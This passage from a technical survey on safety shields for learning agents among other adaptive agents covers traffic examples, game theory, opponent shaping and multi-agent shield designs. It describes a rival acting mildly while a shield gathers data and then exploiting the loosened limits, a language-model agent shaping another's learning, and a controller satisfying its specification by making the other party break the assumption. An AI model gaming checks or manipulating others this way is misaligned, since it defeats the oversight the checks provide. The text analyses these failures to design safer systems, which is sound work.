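Their theorem on collisions is also weak. It applies only if the rounds converge, and it adds up the failure probabilities over all people and all forecast steps. With a failure probability of 0.05, five steps and ten people, the sum is 2.5, so the lower bound on the probability of staying safe is negative and guarantees nothing. The same is true with five people, the smallest crowd in the tests. A smaller failure probability would fix this but would widen the margins.

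### Reusing old records

An engineer may be able to adjust old records to a new policy instead of collecting new ones. *Off-policy* methods do this, usually by giving more weight to records that the new policy would produce more often. If a car went at 20% of its opportunities in the records and will go at 80% under the new policy, each record of going counts four times as much. A record of ten decisions in a row can have a weight of $4^{10}$, about a million, so a few records may determine the margin.

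Reweighting also assumes that drivers respond to each action the same way under both policies. Binny and Dixit class *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by Kuipers and colleagues, as a method that doesn't allow the other agents' policies to change. Reweighting would not correct the yielding rate in the recordings of polite and hurried drivers either.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, use a forecaster that takes the ego agent's planned controls as input. They divide the possible situations, including those plans, into regions and calibrate a separate margin for each. They assume that the error distribution shifts within a region by at most a constant times the region's size. If the shift is at most 0.04, a 90% guarantee uses the margin that covers 94% of the recorded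 errors. If it could be 0.10 or more, the guarantee fails and the regions have to be smaller. Smaller regions quickly require more data, since dividing eight input variables into ten intervals each gives 100 million regions, and each needs its own records.

In simulated driving among several pedestrians, Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99.5% and higher average speeds than the methods they compared against. Their guarantee covers changes in how often different situations arise, but it assumes the errors in any given situation stay the same, so it doesn't cover pedestrians who learn the car's policy. They also note that behaviour can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing.

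The method in Prashar's 2024 master's thesis, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, widens the margin only when another driver's behaviour no longer resembles the training data. This avoids unnecessary caution in ordinary traffic, but the planner can respond only after the other driver has started to behave differently. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Huang and colleagues compared with their own method, continuously adjusts the margin according to recent errors. Its guarantee holds only on average over a long time, so a car could satisfy it with margins that are too wide on empty roads and too narrow at busy junctions.

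## What if the other agents are learning too?

Adaptive margins respond to a change in behaviour after it has happened. If the other agents learn from their encounters with the ego agent, their behaviour may keep changing, in a direction that depends on what the shield allows. A *learning agent* is one whose policy changes with experience, such as a driver getting used to a type of car or a program that another company is training on the same roads.

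### Nonstationarity

Let $b$ stand for the other agents' actions, and let $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ be the probability of reaching state $s'$ when the ego agent takes action $a$ and the others take $b$. $T$ describes the physics, which stays the same. If the others follow the policy $\sigma_k$ after $k$ rounds of learning, the ego agent faces the transition probabilities

$$P_k(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \sigma_k(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

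These probabilities average over the others' policies, so they change whenever those policies do, which is called *nonstationarity*. A shield computed from $P_0$ is then based on policies the other agents no longer follow.

The total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_k$ is at most the distance between $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_k$, so the earlier error bound applies. Suppose each round of learning moves the others' policy by at most 0.005 in any state. A risk calculated over ten steps may then be wrong by up to 0.049 after one round and up to 0.40 after ten. This calculation works only for agents that adapt slowly. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* distinguishes them from agents that change abruptly, whose policies have no such limit on how far they can move in a round.

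*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later survey, attributes this kind of nonstationarity to the structured learning of the other agents, not to random noise that would be easy to approximate. This matters for a shield because random drift might raise or lower the true risk, while a learning agent moves towards whatever increases its reward, and the shield affects which behavior does that.

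The earlier survey sorts the remedies into five families:

| Family | What the ego agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Treats the others' policies as fixed | Wrong as soon as they change |
| Forget | Discards old observations and relies on recent ones | Guarantees may hold only if the others use the same algorithm |
| Respond to target opponents | Prepares for a particular kind of opponent | Adapts poorly to any other kind |
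| Learn opponent models | Works out the current strategy and responds to it | Assumes that changes are infrequent and not strategic |
| Theory of mind | Models opponents that are modelling it | Needs a list of basic strategies and a lot of computation |

The Pac-Man shield belongs to the first family, and so does the adaptive shield that never discards its records, even though it keeps learning. A worst-case shield is designed for one target opponent, the most harmful one possible.

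### A game of chicken

An example with invented payoffs shows how a shield can change what another agent learns. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives the ego agent's payoff, then the other driver's.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ego agent goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

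This game has a Nash equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability $q$, the ego agent earns $-10q + (1-q) = 1 - 11q$ by going straight and $-q$ by swerving. These payoffs are equal when $q = 0.1$. By symmetry, each driver goes straight 10% of the time, they crash in 1% of encounters, and each earns −0.1 on average.

Now a designer adds a shield that forbids any risk of a crash, so the ego agent always swerves. The other driver earns 1 by going straight and 0 by swerving, so it eventually learns to go straight every time.

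| Stage | Ego agent goes straight | Other goes straight | Crashes | Ego agent's average | Other's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10% | 10% | 1% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Shield on, other has not adapted | 0% | 10% | 0% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shield on, other has adapted | 0% | 100% | 0% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weaker shield, other has adapted | 5% | 100% | 5% | −1.45 | 0.45 |

The shield still prevents every crash, as guaranteed, and the two drivers are even better off in total. But the ego agent now loses ten times as much. A test against the original opponent would not have revealed this, because in the second row the shield appears to prevent every crash without any loss.

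The weaker shield in the last row lets the ego agent go straight 5% of the time, half as often as before. Its designer multiplies this by the 10% rate at which the other driver was earlier measured going straight, and expects crashes in 0.5% of encounters. But the other driver does better by going straight whenever the ego agent goes straight less than 10% of the time, so the other driver again learns to always go straight. Crashes rise to 5% of encounters, five times the rate without a shield.

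Removing the shield later would also be dangerous, just as making a timid car more assertive can be. If the ego agent went back to going straight 10% of the time, 10% of encounters would end in a crash, and the other driver would be indifferent between continuing to go straight and swerving.

### Ordinary regret and policy regret

One way to judge a learning algorithm is its *regret*, the difference between the losses it suffered and those of the best fixed action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari distinguish two versions of this comparison. Let $X_t$ be the ego agent's action in round $t$, and let the loss $f_t$ depend on all its actions so far, because the opponent may react to them. In Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, ordinary regret is

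$$\max_y\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},\,y)\Big],$$

and policy regret is

$$\max_y\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(y,\dots,y)\Big].$$

Ordinary regret replaces the ego agent's action in each round but keeps the opponent's reaction to the original history, whereas policy regret replaces the whole history, so the opponent reacts to the new history.

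Suppose the shielded ego agent has 1,000 encounters with a driver who already goes straight every time. The ego agent swerves each time and earns −1,000. Going straight against the same moves would have earned −10,000, so its ordinary regret is zero. But if the driver would start to swerve after 20 crashes, an ego agent that always went straight would earn $20 \times (-10) + 980 = 780$, so the policy regret is 1,780.

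Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into making every alternative look bad. The shield has this effect by accident. The ego agent has taught the other driver never to swerve, so going straight looks disastrous.

Low policy regret is still the wrong goal for a shield, since reaching it here takes 20 crashes. But policy regret is a better measure than ordinary regret of how much the shield reduces reward. An engineer who reports only ordinary regret would conclude that the shield doesn't reduce reward at all.

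No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. The proof uses an opponent that responds only to the ego agent's first action. If that action is $y$, the agent suffers a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it suffers none. Learning doesn't help the agent, because its later actions don't affect the loss. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that starts with $y$ half the time loses about 500 on average, while one that always plays another action loses nothing.

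If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the agent can account for the opponent's reactions by repeating each chosen action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and learning only from the batch's average loss. With a memory of 10 rounds and batches of 100, at most a tenth of each batch reflects the opponent's reaction to earlier behaviour. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, Arora and colleagues prove that policy regret over $T$ rounds then grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$ when the batch size is chosen well, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The same reasoning supports leaving a car's policy in place until local drivers have adjusted to it. However, batching gives no protection while the agent is learning, and the agent may repeat a dangerous action for a whole batch.

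### Learning that anticipates learning

Instead of waiting for the opponent to adjust, the ego agent can predict how its own policy will affect the opponent's next update. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call their version of this method LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes its parameters in the direction that increases its own reward, as if the other agent were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take such a step, of size $\eta$, and maximises

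$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

For small steps, this leads to the update

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2,$$

where $\delta$ is the LOLA agent's own step size. The first term is the naive update. The second multiplies two effects: how much a change in the opponent's policy would matter to the ego agent, and how much the ego agent's policy alters the direction in which the opponent learns.

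In the chicken game, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the ego agent and the other driver go straight. Then $V_1 = p - q - 10pq$ and $V_2 = q - p - 10pq$, and the update for $p$ is

$$\delta\,\big[(1-10q) + 10\eta\,(1+10p)\big].$$

At the random equilibrium, the first term is zero and the second is $20\eta$, so a LOLA agent starts going straight more often, and the other driver learns to swerve. But if the shield has already led to the outcome where the ego agent always swerves and the other driver always goes straight, the bracket is $-9 + 10\eta$. This is negative unless $\eta$ exceeds 0.9, which would mean the other driver changes its behavior almost completely in one step. Looking one step ahead is therefore not enough to undo the shield's effect.

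Foerster and colleagues' main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 0 and the other earns −3. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The table gives average rewards per round, with later rounds counting slightly less.

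| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Expects a LOLA opponent | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Naive learners ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Even a naive learner did better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner. Agents gained nothing more by anticipating a LOLA opponent's more sophisticated learning.

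These agents could read each other's exact parameters. In a larger game where two players collected coloured coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents with this access picked up were their own colour. When they had to estimate the opponent's policy from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%. Picking up coins indiscriminately gives about 50%.

The result also depends on the assumed size of the opponent's learning step. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) varied this assumption in a related prisoner's dilemma. The agents defected when the assumed step was much smaller than the real one, and mutual cooperation was almost certain when the assumed step was about three times the real one. Setting the assumed step to the opponent's true learning speed would therefore not have worked best.

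### Shaping language-model agents

*Opponent shaping* means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on what others learn. Unlike LOLA, later methods don't require knowledge of the opponent's learning rule. The shaping agent plays many episodes against an opponent that learns between them, and is trained on its total reward across all the episodes. It is therefore rewarded for making the opponent learn behaviour that benefits the shaping agent.

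*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this idea to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Each series had five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent, another copy of the model, updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only after the series. The shaper's prompt included the last round's moves and a count of how often each combination of moves had occurred.

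| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a lone stag hunter fares badly. Without a shaper, 90% of stag-hunt runs settled on the safer, less rewarding choice, but both players learned to hunt the stag when there was one.

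In the game of chicken, two naive learners always settled on one going straight and the other swerving, and either player could be the one to swerve. The shaper sharply reduced its own swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve. A shield that forbids going straight forces the ego agent to swerve, as this opponent did.

The experiments used very simple games with one-word moves, one small model, and opponents that didn't try to shape other agents. The opponents also changed through further training, so the results don't apply directly to a language model whose parameters stay fixed after deployment. Garcia Segura and colleagues checked that extra information alone did not explain the shaper's advantage. The shaper also succeeded against opponents with different starting habits.

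A shield that re-estimates risks from new data is a learner, so another agent might shape it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually exploited it. A rival could similarly behave mildly while a shield collects data, then become aggressive once the shield has loosened its restrictions. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments included a shield.

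Whether a shielded ego agent can shape others depends on how it punishes them. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting lowers the opponent's reward but causes no physical harm, so a shield need not block it. In chicken, the punishment is a crash. An opponent that learns only from experience won't learn to swerve unless the ego agent sometimes goes straight, which the shield is meant to prevent.

### The snake that cut off its rival

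*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested a shield in a competitive two-player version of Snake. A player wins by being first to eat all the apples of its own colour or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the snakes' heads collide, the game is a tie. The shielded agent chooses a corridor at each crossing, and while its snake travels along that corridor, the shield calculates the risks of the next choices.

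The rival was a trained agent, and the shield modelled it with fixed probabilities of taking each route from each crossing. Unlike the Pac-Man ghost model, this model doesn't include the ego agent's position. Könighofer and colleagues leave truly adverse behaviour out of scope and note that rivals whose moves depend on history would need a different model.

A simple learning agent with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead never lost by colliding during training. In 100 games afterwards, it won 96 with the shield on, while the agent trained without a shield won 54. Another agent, based on a neural network, received 10 points for eating an apple and 100 for winning. All three versions of it trained with shields concentrated on cutting off the rival instead of eating apples. The shield let them get close to the rival at little risk, though the rewards also encouraged this tactic.

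A rival that kept learning might stay away from the ego agent and race for apples, which could work well against a strict shield. In a test with a more cautious agent, a shield that blocked any route with a collision risk above 1% sometimes kept the agent from its apples, giving the rival time to finish first. The rival might also learn to approach head-on, as in the chicken game, because the shield would make the ego agent turn away.

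The shield's risk estimates could also be wrong. Suppose a collision in a corridor happens only if the rival turns towards the ego agent at two crossings in a row, and the model gives each turn a probability of 0.1. The shield calculates a risk of 1% and lets the ego agent enter the corridor. But a rival that has learned to chase would make both turns every time, and the ego agent, which cannot reverse, would crash.

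The ego agent's own training would provide little backup, because the agents trained with a shield had learned to rely on it. Over 1,000 games with the shield switched off, the agent trained without one won 870, while those trained with one won between 698 and 776. With the shield on, all of them won more than 900.

The shield calculated risks up to 17 steps ahead in less than a second, so an engineer could update the rival's probabilities between games. It would be harder to learn the new probabilities before the rival has used its new tactic successfully.

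### Which guarantees survive?

In Snake, if the model gives a positive probability to every move the rival can make, then a route with a calculated risk of exactly zero is one where no sequence of those moves leads to a collision within the horizon. The route therefore stays safe over that horizon however the rival's probabilities change. A worst-case shield extends this protection to every action it allows.

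With this protection, the ego agent loses the difference between what it earned before and its *security level*, the most it can guarantee itself against the most harmful opponent. In chicken, an ego agent that goes straight with probability $p$ earns $-1-9p$ against a driver who always goes straight, so the most it can guarantee is −1, by always swerving. The shielded agent earns the same −1 once the other driver has adapted. The loss is smaller in traffic when the ego agent can watch the other driver and still stop, because it doesn't have to choose in advance.

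A robust shield keeps its guarantee as long as the other agents' new policies stay within its sets of probabilities. If its designer can bound how fast they learn, she can also leave a margin for drift. With a change of at most 0.005 per round and a ten-step horizon, a shield that must keep the true risk below 0.10 could allow calculated risks up to 0.05, if she re-estimates the model accurately after every round. She might be able to test this bound for a program that learns in small steps, but she would have to assume it for human drivers.

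Waiting for the other agents to finish learning before measuring their behaviour may not help, because learners that influence one another may never settle, like the forecasters in Piliouras and Yu's simulation.

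## What if every agent carries a shield?

A designer who can't predict what other agents will do may still be able to limit it. If every robot in a warehouse follows a rule that forbids certain movements, each robot's shield can rely on that rule, whatever the other robots learn. The designer then no longer has to predict reactions, but the rules must be strong enough and every agent must follow them.

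### Robots that share a swerve

Suppose two round robots, each 1.4 metres wide, drive straight at each other at 1 metre per second, with 5 metres between their centres. Their relative velocity, the left robot's velocity minus the right robot's, is (2, 0), where the first component is along the line between them and the second is sideways. The robots will collide if the relative velocity points within about 16 degrees of that line, which is the angle whose sine is 1.4/5. Roboticists call the velocities that lead to a collision a *velocity obstacle*. The smallest change that takes the relative velocity out of the obstacle is $2 \times 0.28 = 0.56$ metres per second, nearly all of it sideways.

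If each robot treats the other as unresponsive, each makes the full course change needed to avoid a collision. Together they turn the relative velocity by 33 degrees, twice as far as necessary. At the next step, each robot checks whether it could go straight again if the other kept swerving. It could, so both return to their old courses and are about to collide again. The robots swerve back and forth because each predicts the other's motion as if its own actions didn't affect it.

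In 2008, Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha proposed *reciprocal velocity obstacles*, in which each robot makes half of the change. A later version, *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), turns this into a simple limit on each robot's velocity. Let $u$ be the smallest change that avoids the collision, $n$ its direction, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ the current velocities. The robots must choose new velocities that satisfy

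$$(v_A' - v_A)\cdot n \ge \tfrac12 |u|, \qquad (v_B' - v_B)\cdot n \le -\tfrac12 |u|.$$

Subtracting the second condition from the first shows that the relative velocity changes by at least $|u|$ in the direction $n$, which takes it out of the obstacle. In the example, the left robot's sideways speed must be at least 0.29 times its forward speed. If both robots do the minimum, they just clear each other. Neither can then go back to driving straight, because the relative velocity would point only 8 degrees off the line.

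ORCA guarantees, without communication between robots, that none will collide within a chosen time, such as the next five seconds. But every robot has to follow the rule, measure the others correctly and be able to change its velocity at once. In an exactly head-on case, they also need a convention such as both turning left. Each neighbour adds a limit on a robot's velocity, and in a dense crowd there may be no velocity that satisfies them all. ORCA then picks the velocity that breaks the limits least, and no longer guarantees that the robots won't collide. It also doesn't guarantee that they will reach their goals.

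### One shield for a whole team

ORCA only works for collisions between moving bodies. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) addresses other kinds of danger by extending the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues to several learning agents. Its central shield treats the team as one player in a game against the environment. The shield checks the agents' combined action and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible.

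They tested it with two agents that had to cross small grid maps. Without a shield, the better of two learning methods still averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions after training, depending on the map. With the shield there were no collisions, and on three of the four maps the agents also reached their targets in fewer steps. A larger penalty for collisions was no substitute for the shield. On two maps, agents trained with the simpler method and a high penalty gave up on reaching their targets.

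The computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on these maps. Their alternative, the *factored* shield, gives each region of the map its own shield. An agent can cross into another region only if both regions' shields allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. In two tests with four agents, factored shields reduced collisions over 20,000 training episodes to zero, from about 207 in the first test and about 14,419 in the second. In the second test, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards despite their collisions.

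Both designs assume that the agents can communicate instantly with a shield that sees several agents' choices. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example of why this is needed, retold here with cars. Two cars are at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each can go or wait, and only going at the same time is unsafe. A central shield can allow the other three combinations. Without communication, neither car knows what the other has chosen, so a shield that allows only actions that are safe whatever the other car does makes both cars wait forever.

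*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) splits a central shield into individual shields that need no communication. The algorithm starts from one safe combination, such as both cars waiting, and tries to add actions one at a time. It adds "go" for the first car, because the second car always waits. It then rejects "go" for the second car, because the first might be going too. The first car therefore has the right of way, and the individual shields permit two combinations instead of the central shield's three. In a 2024 poster, Melcer reports that agents with such shields had no collisions in grid worlds, during training or afterwards, while agents without them had thousands during training.

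These guarantees still hold as the cars learn. However a car's policy changes, its shield allows only the listed actions, and every combination of listed actions is safe. Like the water-tank shield, these shields need no probabilities, only a correct list of what can happen after each combination.

### Promises that rest on other promises

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the central shield. In their main example, ten cars drive in a line, each of which has to stay between 0 and 200 metres from the car in front. A car's own shield cannot guarantee this, because the car behind might ram it and bring it to a halt. Brorholt and colleagues therefore design each shield on the assumption that the car behind never does so, which that car's shield has to guarantee. This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a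 method for proving that a large system is correct one component at a time.

The method fails if the promises depend on each other. Suppose both cars at the bridge promise that there will be no crash. The first car's designer checks its shield assuming that the second car keeps this promise. That assumption rules out a crash, so she sees no reason to forbid going. The second car's designer reasons in the same way. Both proofs are valid, both shields allow going, and the cars crash. Each proof shows only that one promise holds if the other does, which is still true when both are broken.

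Brorholt and colleagues prevent this by putting the agents in an order and letting each rely only on those before it. In the line of cars, the rearmost car relies on no other car, the next relies on the rearmost, and so on towards the front. At the bridge, the car first in the order would have to be safe whatever the second did, so it would always wait, and the second could then go.

The separate shields are also much faster to compute. For three cars, the researchers stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum distance cut to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full problem, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and every car could use a copy of it.

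Policies trained with these shields had no safety violations in testing, and their average cost, the sum of the distances between cars, was as low as 26,435. The best policy trained without a shield reached 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing.

An ordering rules out some useful arrangements in which two agents rely on each other. Adalat and colleagues allow these by checking all the promises together. Their algorithm starts with every possible situation and removes any in which a promise is already broken. It also removes any in which it can't give each agent a list of allowed actions such that every combination keeps the team within the remaining situations. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. If the starting situation remains, no promise can be the first to fail, so the agents can safely rely on each other.

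In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A shield that allows for anything the door-holders might do has to keep the runner out. If the holders' shields enforce a promise to stay on their plates, the runner can go through. The designer supplies a limited language for writing promises, and the program searches it for sets of promises that pass the check. In the largest tests, it considered up to 12,001 sets, and up to 390 passed. During training, it tries the sets that passed and favours those that earn the team more reward, switching only between episodes.

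### Agents that see different things

The agents so far can all observe whatever matters for safety. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, drop this condition. In one of their examples, two agents must choose the same action in one situation and opposite actions in another, and only the first agent can tell the situations apart. The solution is for the second agent to always take one fixed action and the first to adapt. No algorithm can find such shields in every case where they exist, so theirs sometimes reports failure when they do.

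Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each agent a shield that tracks every situation the team could be in, based on what that agent has seen so far, and allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them. They tested it on small grids with agents that chose at random from the permitted actions. Without a shield, 73% of runs with two agents and 97% of runs with three ended in a collision. The table shows the results for their least cautious shield on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles.

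| Agents | How far each can see | Collisions | Shield ran out of safe actions | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The zero collision counts are less reassuring than they look, because in up to 41% of runs a shield reached a point where it had no action that was certain to be safe, and a real robot would still have to do something. A more cautious shield never ran out of safe actions in these tests, but mostly because it kept the agents in place. With that shield, all the agents reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs.

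### Keeping a specification by breaking its assumption

A different problem arises when an assumption concerns someone without a shield, such as a human driver. Suppose a car's shield must prevent rear-end collisions as long as the driver behind keeps a gap of at least two seconds. Both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres apart, so the gap is exactly two seconds. The shielded car then brakes to half its speed over two seconds. If the driver behind hasn't reacted yet, the gap is now 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds at that driver's speed.

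The designer's car has now made the assumption false. In logic, a statement of the form "if $A$, then $G$" is true whenever $A$ is false, so the car has met its specification even if the other driver runs into it.

This is a known problem in *reactive synthesis*, which constructs a controller automatically from a logical specification. The algorithm searches for any controller that makes the formula true, and forcing the environment to break the assumption works as well as keeping the guarantee. Researchers have proposed several repairs:

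- The controller must always leave the environment able to keep its assumptions. Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck published an algorithm for this in 2019, for assumptions that something will keep happening, such as a door opening from time to time.
- The algorithm prefers controllers that help the environment keep its assumptions, so that both the assumption and the guarantee hold. Roderick Bloem, Rüdiger Ehlers and Robert Könighofer worked out a ranking of this kind in 2015.
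- A small violation of the assumption may cause only a small violation of the guarantee, so the controller can't ignore its duties as soon as somebody else makes a mistake.

Under the first repair, the car could brake only as hard as the driver behind can match. That still leaves out part of her reaction, because she may not respond as well as she can. If she is looking at her phone, for example, she may fail to keep the gap.

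The shields of Brorholt and colleagues don't have this problem, because each agent's own shield enforces the guarantee that other agents rely on. If the model is right, nothing the later agents do can make an earlier agent break its guarantee.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For cars, the best-known set of common rules is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. It turns ideas such as "don't hit the car in front" and "don't cut in recklessly" into formulas. A car travelling at speed $v_r$ behind one at speed $v_f$ must keep a distance of at least

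$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration before it reacts. After that it brakes at $b$ or harder, while the front car never brakes harder than $B$. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and $a$, $b$ and $B$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres.

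The proposal guarantees that there are no collisions if every car follows the rules. If only one car follows them, the guarantee is only that this car never causes a collision, as the rules define causing one. Other cars may still hit it.

RSS does not need to forecast what the front car will do, so it resembles a worst-case shield that allows for fewer actions. Its limits on those actions are still assumptions about behaviour. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 45 metres, not the 40 the formula gave.

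Drivers could also learn to exploit the rules, like the pedestrians in Millard-Ball's argument. They are likely to merge into a 40-metre gap in busy traffic, and the car then has to brake until the gap is long enough again, so it would remain blameless but travel more slowly. Being blameless also doesn't fully protect the car's passengers, since a driver who follows too closely can still hit it from behind.

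### When some agents carry no shield

Cars with shields will share the road with human drivers for a long time, so it matters how far these guarantees hold when only some agents follow the rules. In the ORCA example, suppose the right robot drives straight while the left one makes its half of the change. Without further changes, their centres would come within 0.69 metres of each other, about half the distance they need. The left robot recalculates at every step and makes half of the remaining change each time, so it may still get out of the way in time, but this is no longer guaranteed.

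When shields rely on promises, the damage from an agent without a shield depends on which other agents relied on it. In the line of ten cars, the environment controls the front car, which has no shield. This does no harm because the other cars' shields allow for anything the front car can do in the model. If the third car from the back had a human driver instead of a shield, the proofs for all the shielded cars ahead of it would fail, because they assume that it never hits the car in front of it. The two cars behind it don't rely on it, so their proofs would still hold as long as it moved in ways the model allows.

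Melcer and colleagues say their method for agents with different observations assumes that all agents follow the same protocol. Mixing different shields can therefore be as dangerous as having none. If one company's shield gives the right of way at the bridge to the first car, and another company's shield in the second car gives it to the second, both cars may enter.

| First car's shield gives priority to | Second car's shield gives priority to | Result |
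|---|---|---|
| First car | First car | Safe, and the first car can go |
| Second car | Second car | Safe, and the second car can go |
| First car | Second car | Both may go and crash |
| Second car | First car | Both wait forever |

Each company could prove that its own shields are safe together, and neither would find the problem by testing only its own cars. Agents that learn to avoid each other in training, like the quadcopters that stayed free of collisions under every margin, may have the same weakness when they meet agents trained elsewhere. A public standard would solve the problem if the companies also agreed on the numbers, which is an advantage of written rules such as RSS over shields that a program generates. Without that agreement, a gap could be safe under one car's value for the hardest braking and unsafe under another's.

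Shielded agents might also improve the behaviour of unshielded ones. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) trained groups of five agents, with zero to five of them shielded, on a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. The game multiplies the fund and divides it equally, so contributing can help the group but leave the contributor worse off. The shield made an agent always contribute.

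Cooperation in the group rose with the number of shielded agents. Part of this rise is automatic, since three agents that always contribute make up 60% of a group of five. The effect was strongest when all five agents shared one neural network, because training the shielded agents then directly changed the others' policies. Cars from rival companies and human drivers don't share a network. They learn from experience, and if shielded cars always give way, as in the game of chicken, the others will learn to go first.
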